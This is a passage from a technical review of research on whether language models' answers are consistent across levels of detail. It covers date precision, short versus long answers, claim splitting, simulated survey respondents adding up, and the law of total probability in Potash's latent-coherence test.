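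The reversal with size is weaker evidence about what models would claim when asked. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a model could give it a low probability because of its style alone. Comparing "Victoria" with "Australia" would be fairer. Pythia also dates from 2023 and was trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so the pattern may not hold for current assistants.

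### Training a model to choose its precision

Ellinger and Groh trained four models to give the most specific answer they could support, using answers from the models themselves.

For birth and death dates and places, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared. If enough answers agreed on 1961 but not on the month, the model learned to reply with the year. If no value appeared in at least 16 answers, it learned to reply "I don't know". These questions carried 95% of the weight in training.

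The other 5% came from a recognition test on questions from GRANOLA-EQ. One of its questions asks where Toby Shapshak was educated, and the listed answers are South Africa, then Makhanda in South Africa, then Rhodes University. For a question like this, the test works as follows:

1. Take the coarsest answer, "South Africa", and compare it with 20 distractors, which are answers to other questions of the same type at the same level.
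2. Check whether the model finds the correct answer more probable than every distractor, and repeat the comparison with two other wordings of the question. The level passes only if the correct answer wins all three times.
3. Move to the next finer answer and repeat, stopping at the first failure.
4. Train the model to reply with the last answer that passed.

A model that recognised Makhanda but ranked another university above Rhodes would learn to answer "Makhanda, South Africa". A model that failed on "South Africa" would get no training answer, even if it would have picked out Rhodes University. Because every coarser level must pass, the model never learns a precise answer without also recognising the coarser facts it implies. This requirement also guards against luck, since a model that ranked answers at random would put the right one above 20 distractors about once in 21 tries. The test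 was so strict that it yielded only 69 to 85 training examples per model, about three quarters of them at the coarsest level.

To judge the results on dates, Ellinger and Groh used a score that charges for mistakes. A correct answer earns

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365),

where w is the length in years of the period it names. A day therefore earns 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer costs 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model is certain of the year and thinks a particular day is right with probability p, naming the day earns 2p − 1 on average. It should therefore name the day only if p is above about 77%.

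Training raised the average score on dates for all four models. Ministral's score rose from −0.24 to 0.30, twice what the original model would have scored if its dates had all been shortened to just the year. Gemma's score reached only 0.16 with training, while shortening all its dates to the year would have raised it to 0.30.

The researchers also tested the models on four types of question left out of training, which asked for a person's spouse, a work's author, a thing's owner or a musician's record label. The table gives accuracy at any level of generality, and how often the answer from before or after training won when the two were compared. A correct answer beat "I don't know", which beat a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers won. The remaining comparisons were ties or pairs of wrong answers.

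| Model | Accuracy | Trained answer preferred | Original answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7% → 38% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12% → 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% → 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% → 36% | 14% | 47% |

Gemma became more accurate after training, but its original answers won far more comparisons than its trained ones. It had often declined to answer before training, and now it gave wrong answers instead. The other models' accuracy gains include some very vague answers. For example, LFM had attributed the poem *Henriade* to Jean Racine and after training attributed it to "a French author", which is correct because Voltaire wrote it. A fixed reply such as "it was written by an author" would still have won more comparisons than it lost against every model.

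Precision followed confidence to some extent. On three sets of questions, training was more likely to make an answer coarser if the original model had given it a low probability. The odds were 1.3 to 11 times as high as for high-probability answers, depending on the model and the questions.

Confident answers can still be wrong. Before training, Gemma gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth date as 29 January 1898, and all 20 of its sampled answers gave the year 1898. After training, it answered "1898". Urey was born on 29 April 1893, so the coarse and precise answers agreed but were both wrong.

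### Measuring how specific an answer is

Dates and places have obvious levels of generality, but it is less clear whether "a skateboarder" is more specific than "California". *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for comparing such phrases, from 0 for the finest to 100 for the coarsest. An existing language model places each phrase in a mathematical space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out. A second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, calculates the score from the phrase's distance from the centre and its relation to 999 fixed reference points. A sentence's score is the average of the scores for the things it refers to. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing the city with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

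Granuscore correctly ordered 89% of answer pairs by specificity when both answers belonged to the same question, and 84% when they could come from different questions. Ellinger and colleagues then applied it to models' answers to four sets of questions. Wrong answers were slightly more specific, averaging 66 compared with 70 for correct ones (lower scores mean more specific answers). But the questions that models got wrong also called for more specific answers, so this difference does not show that extra detail caused the errors.

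The scale works less well on the kind of comparison needed to evaluate training. Ellinger and Groh had people compare the specificity of original and trained answers to the same question, and Granuscore matched their ranking on 58% of the 162 pairs they could rank. Adding word count raised this to 70%, and a judge model reached 75%. Granuscore also measures only how specific an answer is, so it can't detect that "4 August 1962" and "1961" conflict.

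### Wrong dates beside right years

If a model answers "1961" when asked for a person's year of birth but gives a wrong date when asked for the day, the two answers contradict each other only if the years differ. "4 August 1962" contradicts "1961" because nobody can be born in both years. "9 August 1961" is consistent with it, and the model's mistake was to give too precise an answer by naming a day that it could not support.

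Many wrong precise answers are consistent with the correct coarse answer. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75%, so about three fifths of the answers marked wrong contained the right year. Some of these may not have been errors, because Ellinger and Groh mark a full date wrong when Wikidata records only the year. If the model also gave the right year when asked for it directly, none of these answers would conflict with it. The remaining quarter of all answers had the wrong year or were unusable. A date with the wrong year would contradict a correct direct answer.

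A poor choice of precision can also produce a contradiction by itself. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to an event having happened in 1961, with no single day in that year above 5%, and a 10% probability to 1 January 1962. If it gives the most likely answer when asked for the year and then for the exact date, it will answer 1961 and 1 January 1962. These answers contradict each other even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The model could avoid the contradiction by not naming a day when its confidence is only 10%.

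Sampling can have the same effect when a model is unsure of the year. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each date question and looked for a value that 16 of them shared. Where they found one, Gemma's answers agreed on the year or something finer for 96% of questions, but LFM's did for only 44%. For the rest, LFM's answers agreed only on a decade or a century. A single mismatch between a date and a year given by LFM could therefore easily be due to chance.

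An investigator can tell these cases apart by asking both questions many times and comparing how often each year appears. If 60% of the full dates fall in 1961 and 60% of the direct answers are "1961", the two levels agree overall, though individual pairs of answers will sometimes conflict. If the figures are 20% and 95%, more sampling will not close the gap. If the gap remains when the questions are reworded, the inconsistency is persistent.

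## A fact asked alone and inside a long answer

A researcher can also vary how much else a model has to write while keeping the level of detail fixed, unlike when asking for a year and then for a day. "When did the First Punic War take place?" asks for one fact, while "Discuss the Punic Wars" calls for a long answer that will probably include the same fact. Here the long answer is the broad one because it covers the whole topic. The linking rule is that any dates it gives for the war must match the dates the model gives when asked for them alone, though it may omit the dates without breaking the rule.

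### Five questions in one

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) makes this comparison with a test called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering). The test uses 600 Wikipedia articles, half heavily read and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question that lists all five. For example, the long question about the Punic Wars covers when the first war occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was and what he famously crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and corrected the 77 that made sense only to someone with the article.

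The long question lists the facts to include, so a model should rarely leave one out. The question is also less open than "Discuss the Punic Wars", so SLAQ is more a test of answering five questions at once than of getting facts right in free writing.

Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, answered the long question and each short question in separate calls. They always output the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect their answers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each fact right or wrong against an answer key. A fact missing from the long answer counted as wrong.

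SLAQ calls a pair of answers "aligned" if both are right or both are wrong, so aligned answers can still contradict each other. For example, the war lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. If a model dates it to "264 to 243 BCE" in the short answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the long one, the pair is aligned because both are wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose this definition to separate facts a model hasn't learned, where both answers are wrong, from facts it has learned but fails to retrieve in one format.

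### How often the formats disagreed

In the October 2025 version of the paper, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues revised in January 2026, most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in each format. Nearly all had an alignment of 73% to 78%, so they were right in one format and wrong in the other for about a quarter of the facts. Every model except the two smallest was more accurate in short answers than in long ones, so its mismatches were more often a correct short answer with a wrong long answer than the reverse.

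The table shows what these figures could mean for 100 facts. The numbers are invented but lie within the reported ranges.

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10 | 45 |

This model has an alignment of 75%, but its long answers contain only 30 of the 45 facts it gets right when asked alone.

The researchers see the similar alignment of large and small models as a sign that this level of agreement is intrinsic to modern language models. But alignment depends on accuracy. A model whose answers in the two formats were unrelated would still have an alignment of about 63% if it got a quarter of the facts right in each, and 50% if it got half of them right. An alignment of 75% is therefore more impressive for a model that gets half the facts right. The tests also included no model above 12 billion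 parameters, so they can't show whether much larger models behave the same way.

A second score counts +1 when both answers are right, −1 when both are wrong and 0 when only one is right. Its average ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call their most critical finding. However, the average always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, so it is negative whenever the model is right less than half the time across the two formats, and it adds no information about whether the answers agreed.

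Marking errors probably account for some of the mismatches. The judge model agreed with a human on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors in the two formats were independent, it would report a mismatch for about 12% of facts even if the tested model's answers always matched. An observed mismatch rate of 25% would then correspond to a true rate of about 17%.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* found only a weak correlation between the values that five models expressed in short responses and in long ones, so the inconsistency between formats may extend beyond facts.

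### Later facts and runs of errors

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the question listed to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. o3-mini may also have tended to write easier questions first. Most models got only 30% to 50% of the short questions right, and it would be surprising if a question were easier at the start of a list of five than on its own. Comparing short-answer accuracy on the first and fifth questions would help settle this, because each short question was asked alone and its position in the list could not affect the answer.

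The researchers also found an effect they call momentum. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong facts in a row, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. They conclude that errors lead to further errors, and likewise for correct answers.

The same pattern can appear even when answers don't affect each other. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half the topics and 20% right on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 40%. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly one the model knows well, so the chance that the next answer is correct rises to about 60%. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is probably one it knows badly, and the chance falls to 24%. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, so some momentum is expected. To test whether one answer affects the next,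 an experimenter could change an earlier answer in the text from right to wrong and see whether accuracy drops on the following fact.

### Switching off parts of the network

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also compared what happened inside four small Qwen models when they produced short and long answers. The two main kinds of component in these models' layers are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which then process the information gathered at each position.

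To find out which components an answer depends on, the researchers set each component's output to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the model's score for the next word of the answer fell. If the score drops from 20 to 15, the component's importance is (20 − 15)/20, or 0.25. They then collected components, starting with the most important, until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. This set is the "pathway" for that word.

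Two pathways are similar if they share many components. If the short answer depends on 10 components and the long answer on 12, with 6 in common, they use 16 different components in total, so their overlap is 6/16, or 0.375. The researchers also compared how the two answers ranked all the components by importance. For answers of several words, they paired the most similar words and averaged the results.

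They then compared 120 facts that a model got right in both formats with 120 that it got right in only one. The average overlap was 0.316 for the first group and 0.272 for the second. The difference was statistically significant, but even when both answers were right, the two pathways shared less than a third of their components on average.

A simple classifier used six measures of similarity to predict which group a fact belonged to. It was 76% accurate according to the paper's results and 78% according to the abstract, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful measure was how similar the ranking of attention heads was for the two answers.

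Switching off a component can show that an answer depends on it, but the classifier shows only that different pathways and mismatched answers tend to occur together. In a mismatched pair, the model has usually written different words, such as "241" in one answer and "243" in the other. The model may need different components to write different words, whatever caused the mistake, so the difference in pathways could be a result of the disagreement rather than its cause. A stronger test would make the model use the short answer's pathway while it writes the long answer, and check whether the correct date appears. The researchers leave interventions on these pathways to future work.

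The classifier is also of little use as a warning because it requires both full answers, and a person had to find the matching passages by hand. Once the passages are matched, it is easier to compare the answers directly.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

SLAQ's answer key lists the five facts to look for, but most long answers have no such key. Researchers therefore often split a long answer into short claims and check each one separately. Suppose a model writes that "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July 1898". The sentence contains three claims:

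| Claim | Supported by an encyclopaedia? |
|---|---|
| Amelia Earhart was American | Yes |
| Amelia Earhart was an aviator | Yes |
| Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1898 | No (she was born in 1897) |

The sentence as a whole is false because one of its three claims is false, though the other two are correct. A researcher can test accuracy by looking up each claim, and consistency by asking the model about each claim in a separate call. If the model then denies that Earhart was born in 1898, it contradicts its long answer.

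*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used both checks. It reports the share of a model's supported claims that the model later judged correct, and the share of its unsupported claims that it later judged incorrect. A model that judged all its own claims correct would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Even advanced models scored below 100% on the first and well above zero on the second. Asking a model again can therefore catch errors, but it also leads the model to reject some true claims.

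Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide errors. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models such as Llama-chat can write paragraphs in which each claim passes a check but the whole is false, because the claims concern different people or things with the same name. For example, a biography might state that John Smith helped lead the Jamestown colony in Virginia and later led Britain's Labour Party. An encyclopaedia supports both claims, but they are about two men who lived more than three centuries apart.

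Connections between claims can also disappear. "The minister resigned because of the strike" might become "the minister resigned" and "there was a strike", which could both be true even if the minister resigned because of ill health. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced DoveScore, a method that also accounts for the relationships between facts. It outperformed existing claim-level methods by over 8%.

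The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. In one example, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* splits a sentence about the actress Jennifer Coolidge's awards into three claims: she has received several accolades, she has received a Golden Globe, and she has received two Emmys. The first adds almost nothing to the other two. If the number of Emmys were wrong, one claim in three would be false, but without the redundant claim, one in two would be.

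### Making a doubtful claim more general

Once a text has been split, the simplest repair is to delete the claims that the model is unsure of. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes Selective Abstraction, which replaces them with more general claims where possible:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions and rates those too.
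4. It keeps the most specific version that exceeds the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does.
5. It combines the remaining claims into a new text.

Suppose a model's confidence is 70 that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, 93 that she was born in Poland and 99 that she was born in Europe. With a threshold of 90, the new text would give her birthplace as Poland. A person checked 582 steps from such series and found that 96.2% were more general than the previous version and followed from it. The confidence ratings are weaker evidence of consistency, because the prompt tells the model to rate a more general claim at least as highly as the claim that implies it.

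The study measures risk as the share of claims in a text that lack support. A language model checks for support by searching Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as unsupported. A person also checked 500 claims. The person agreed with 92% of the model's "supported" labels, and the model found 91% of the claims the person judged supported.

To measure how much information the new text retains, the study asks how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

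I(c) = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind).

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The formula therefore gives "born in London" a score of about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so deleting a false birthplace also counts as losing information.

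A higher threshold lowers the risk but also removes more detail. The study therefore plotted risk against the information retained at many thresholds and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means a lower average risk for the same amount of information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with deletion, for biographies and for questions on 38 subjects.

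| Model | Biographies | 38 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.5% | 9.9% |

Selective Abstraction did better than deletion in all ten comparisons. It had a smaller advantage over a method that let the model revise each doubtful claim freely, without first writing a series of versions. Compared with that method, its area was on average 7% smaller for biographies and 8% smaller for the 38 subjects. It also had a lower risk than DRAG adapted to long answers, at the same level of retained information.

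The method cannot remove errors that the model is confident about. In a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims were initially unsupported. A threshold of 75 cut this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. The revised text still gave his date of death as 11 August 1993, which is ten years too late.

Editing claims separately can also leave a doubtful detail in place elsewhere. The same revision changed Cukor's date of birth from 4 August 1899 to "the 1890s" but still gave his age at death as 94. A reader could use that age and the supposed date of death to work out that he was born between August 1898 and August 1899.

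In another example, Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. With a threshold of 90, the revised text left out the $115 million and stated that the campaign had generated $2.8 million in the 2010s, which made the additional sum look like the total.

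## The probability of a whole and of its parts

Comparing a long answer with short ones requires finding the matching claims. Numbers are easier to compare because the parts must add up to the whole. For example, the number of men in a population must equal the number of black men plus all other men. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, imagine a model that estimates 100 black men, 102 other men and 300 men in total. The two groups add up to 202, so at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

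### Adding up simulated survey respondents

Li and colleagues compared opinions instead of head counts. Some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents by telling the model what kind of person to answer as. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models two multiple-choice questions, on abortion and on unauthorized immigrants, from a large 2020 survey of Americans. They described the respondent by sex alone, then added race, education and religion one at a time. The most detailed descriptions covered 395 kinds of people, such as Hispanic, Roman Catholic men with a graduate degree.

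They treated the probability a model gave to each option as the share of the group that would choose it. In a real survey, the share of all women who choose an option is the average of the shares in each subgroup of women, weighted by subgroup size.

The models' answers on abortion were not consistent in this way. When the description included all four characteristics, the most popular option for GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was to permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. When the description was less detailed, the most popular option was to leave abortion to personal choice.

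Li and colleagues also calculated an accuracy score, the chance that an answer drawn from the model's probabilities matches that of a randomly chosen member of the group. For women's views on abortion, GPT-4 scored about 0.5 when the description gave only the sex, and about 0.35 when the researchers combined its answers for the most detailed groups. The two sets of answers therefore differ, but the combined answers were not necessarily less realistic, because the score is highest for a model that always gives the most popular answer. About half of the survey's respondents chose the "personal choice" option, so a model that always chose it would score about 0.50 for the whole sample, while one that reproduced the survey's shares exactly would score about 0.33.

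A model that always gives the most popular answer can also break the sum rule, even if it identifies every majority correctly. Suppose women are divided into three equally large groups, and support for a policy is 60% in two of them and 10% in the third. Overall support is 43%, so the model would answer "oppose" for women as a whole. But it would answer "support" for two of the three groups, which implies 67% support. Li and colleagues suspect that models do tend towards the most common answer, because training rewards likely predictions. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from treating a model's guess about a typical person as an estimate of a population.

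Answers on immigration were more consistent across levels, probably because the models gave nearly everyone the same opinion. GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models assigned one option a probability above 95% for almost every detailed group, while only about 30% of the groups in the survey were that uniform. When all the groups have the same answer, their average always matches it, so Li and colleagues advise checking consistency and variety together.

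Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested newer models by dividing a population in two, dividing each part again, and comparing estimates at different depths. They also found widespread violations. Estimates built from small groups were often closer to human data than the model's direct estimate for the whole population, a pattern they call the macro fallacy. They conclude that the models contained relevant information about the groups, but that their answers about the whole did not reliably reflect it.

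### From counts to probabilities

Dividing counts by a total turns the sum rule into a rule about probabilities. Suppose a survey includes 1,000 men, of whom 300 are under 35. If 60% of the younger men and 40% of the 700 older men support a policy, there are 180 + 280 = 460 supporters, so a randomly chosen man from the survey supports the policy with probability 0.46. Multiplying each group's share of the men by its rate of support and adding the results gives the same probability, since 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46.

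This is the weighted rule from the start of the report, called the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z).

The probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. This average can't be lower than the lowest conditional probability or higher than the highest. A model's estimates would therefore be inconsistent if they put support at 60% among younger men, 40% among older men and 65% among all men, whatever proportion of the men were younger.

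The law also applies when someone has to infer a hidden, or latent, condition from evidence. Potash tested this case in *Latent Coherence*. He started from Scientist AI, a proposal by the research organisation LawZero for a system that makes predictions instead of pursuing goals. Such a system could give a probability directly or average over possible explanations, and its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. Potash wanted to know whether current models are consistent without that training.

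### Questions about a hidden condition

In one of the test items, a model reads several reports about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. A newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette reports that the plant will not close, and the model has to work out from the records how likely the Gazette is to be careful. It answers each of these questions in a separate call:

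| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The correct answers satisfy the law, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The test has four families of items:

| Family | What the model reads | Condition |
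|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim, with each source's track record | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| HoVer | Reports on the separate parts of a claim | Whether one part is true, or whether a source is careful |
| Causal | A table of counts, such as batteries by charging method and capacity kept | Which production line a battery came from |

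The HoVer items come from an existing collection of claims that each combine several facts. Potash had language models split the claims and replace the real names with invented ones, so that the tested models could not answer from memory. One claim is that a publisher with offices in a certain building publishes a certain author, whose books cover the Cold War and other subjects. The whole claim is false if the publisher does not publish that author, so its probability is the probability that the publisher does, 0.487, times the probability of the whole claim if the publisher does, 0.939, or about 0.46.

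The source, diagnostic and HoVer items come in two versions. The fully specified version states every probability needed for an exact calculation. The verbal version uses phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful", so the model has to supply the probabilities itself.

### Separating inconsistency from noise

To measure the gap between a model's direct answer and its other answers, Potash first combines the other answers:

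D = Σ P̂(z) × P̂(X | z),

where the hats mark probabilities given by the model. The residual is the difference between the direct answer and D in log-odds:

r = logit P̂(X) − logit D, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.42 that the plant will close, but its other answers combine to give 0.307. The log-odds are −0.32 and −0.81, so the residual is 0.49. A positive residual means that the direct answer is higher than the combined one.

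Log-odds give more weight to differences between small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. When both estimates are close to one half, they differ by roughly 2.5 percentage points if the residual is 0.1. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash raises any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers any above 0.99 to 0.99.

A residual from one set of answers could still be due to wording or chance. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If rᵢₖ is the residual for case i with wording k, and r̄ᵢ is the average over the three wordings, then for n cases:

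noise² = (1/n) Σᵢ varₖ(rᵢₖ)

persistent² = (1/n) Σᵢ r̄ᵢ² − noise²/3

The noise formula measures how much the residual changes with the wording, and the persistent formula measures how far the average residual is from zero. Averaging three answers leaves a third of the noise variance, so the persistent formula subtracts that amount. If the result is negative, Potash counts it as zero.

The table applies the formulas to two invented models with two cases each.

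| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals in case 1 | 0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Residuals in case 2 | −0.3, 0.4, −0.1 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.4 |
| Mean size with the first wording | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Persistent residual | 0 | 0.29 |

Model A looks less consistent than model B if an investigator asks each question once, but only model A's residuals average to zero. A fixed correction would not make model B consistent either, because its direct answer is too high in one case and too low in the other.

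The three wordings can't rule out every effect of phrasing. Every question about a condition asked the model to suppose that it had learned that the condition held "from a completely reliable check". If a model misread that phrase, the resulting inconsistency would appear in all three wordings and count as persistent.

### What seven models did

Potash compared seven models on 90 items with a hidden condition. The mean residual in the table uses only the first wording, so it includes noise. The persistent residual comes from 83 cases that the models answered in all three wordings.

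| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap in percentage points | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
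| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were each significantly more consistent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's inconsistency was mostly noise, which averaging repeated answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's persisted in every wording. DeepSeek was almost perfectly consistent on most items and persistently inconsistent on a few.

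The 83 cases come from only 57 items, so the intervals are wide. Opus's persistent residual, for example, is estimated at zero but could be larger than GPT-6.1 Sol's. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, partly because of cost. Gemini's mean residual also depends on how extreme answers are treated, and would rise to 0.37 if answers were limited to the range from 0.001 to 0.999.

Persistent inconsistency varied mainly from item to item. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were slightly higher on average than their other answers implied, and Gemini's were slightly lower. A positive residual on the HoVer items would fit the way people often overestimate the probability that several things are all true, but Gemini's residual was negative.

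More reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, Opus about 500, and DeepSeek about 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wordings that drew more reasoning did not produce more or less consistent answers.

### Where the answers stopped adding up

No model's mean residual was above 0.055 on fully specified source and diagnostic items. These items are ordinary calculations, and a model that calculates every probability correctly is automatically consistent. The result shows that the models could do the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of whether their answers agree when they have to use judgment. It also comes from only ten items.

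Stating every probability did not always remove the inconsistency. On the fully specified HoVer items, mean residuals ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Haiku.

Turning words into numbers was not the main difficulty either, since six of the seven models had mean residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on verbal diagnostic items. On verbal HoVer items, which require a model to combine several uncertain facts with several sources of uncertain reliability, Gemini's mean residual rose to 0.64 and Haiku's to 0.80.

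The causal items show one mistake especially clearly. In one of them, technicians have charged some batteries slowly and others quickly, and the table shows how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

| Production line | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
| Newer | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |

The model has to estimate what share would have kept their capacity if the technicians had charged every battery slowly. Among the batteries they did charge slowly, 132 of 196 did so, or 67%. But 71% of those came from the older line, where slow charging worked better, while only 54% of all 300 batteries did. The correct answer uses the proportions for all the batteries:

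0.54 × (110/139) + 0.46 × (22/57) = 0.605.

DeepSeek gave the correct share for each line and the correct success rates, but its direct answer was 0.6735, the rate among the batteries that had in fact charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Neither model repeated it on the other four causal items, and the other five models had almost no inconsistency on any of them.

### Using the gap to find errors

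A residual can help identify unreliable answers when the correct answer is unknown. Potash ranked each model's answers by the size of the residual and by the error in the direct answer, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.62, depending on the model. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less. However, only two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and four of Opus's had residuals above 0.5.

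Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the residual. The direct answer and the combined answer D are both estimates of the same true probability. If they are 1 apart in log-odds, they can't both be within 0.4 of the truth. In general:

size of residual ≤ error of direct answer + error of combined answer.

A large residual therefore requires a large error in at least one of the two estimates. Even if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the residual and the error of the direct answer would be about 0.37. Differences in difficulty between real items can raise the correlation, because hard items tend to produce larger errors in both estimates. The observed figures are useful for deciding which answers to check, but they are weak evidence of any connection between consistency and accuracy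 beyond these effects.

A small residual does not guarantee accuracy. When the residual was 0.1 or less, the direct answer was still 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds from the truth on average. Some of this error comes from the verbal items, where a model may reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number from the one the item was based on.

A large residual also does not show which estimate is wrong. Among cases with a residual above 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's 25 cases and 28% of Haiku's 32. Across all cases, the combined answer was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so breaking up the question did not usually improve the estimate.

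### Choosing a category before a label

The same choice arises when a company uses a model to sort customers' messages. The model can choose directly among 150 specific requests, or first choose a broad category and then a request within it. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared these approaches in Jev and Laya, two systems that give a probability for every option on a list. Jev is a commercial service from TypeSafe, and Laya is a small system that researchers can run on their own computers.

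Joy used 2,500 texts from three existing datasets. TREC contains factual questions, which the systems had to classify by the kind of answer they call for. CLINC150 and MASSIVE contain requests to a digital assistant. For each text, the systems answered one question about the broad category and one about the specific label. They also answered one question per category about the label, assuming that category was correct.

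The answers should satisfy two rules. The probability of a category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its labels. The probability of a label should equal the probability of its category times the probability of the label given that category. The table applies both rules to the TREC question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" The correct label is "distance", in the category "numeric".

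| Probability | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric, asked directly | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Numeric, summed from its labels | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| Distance, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Distance, calculated through the categories | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Jev was somewhat inconsistent but favoured "distance" either way. When Laya chose among all 50 labels, it gave "sport" a probability of 0.94. Calculating through the categories gave the right answer.

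To measure disagreement about the categories, Joy calculated how much probability would have to move between them to make the two sets of figures match. The average was 22% to 35% of the total for Jev and 42% to 69% for Laya, depending on the dataset. The next table shows how often the most probable label was correct under each approach.

| Dataset | Jev, direct | Jev, through categories | Laya, direct | Laya, through categories |
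|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
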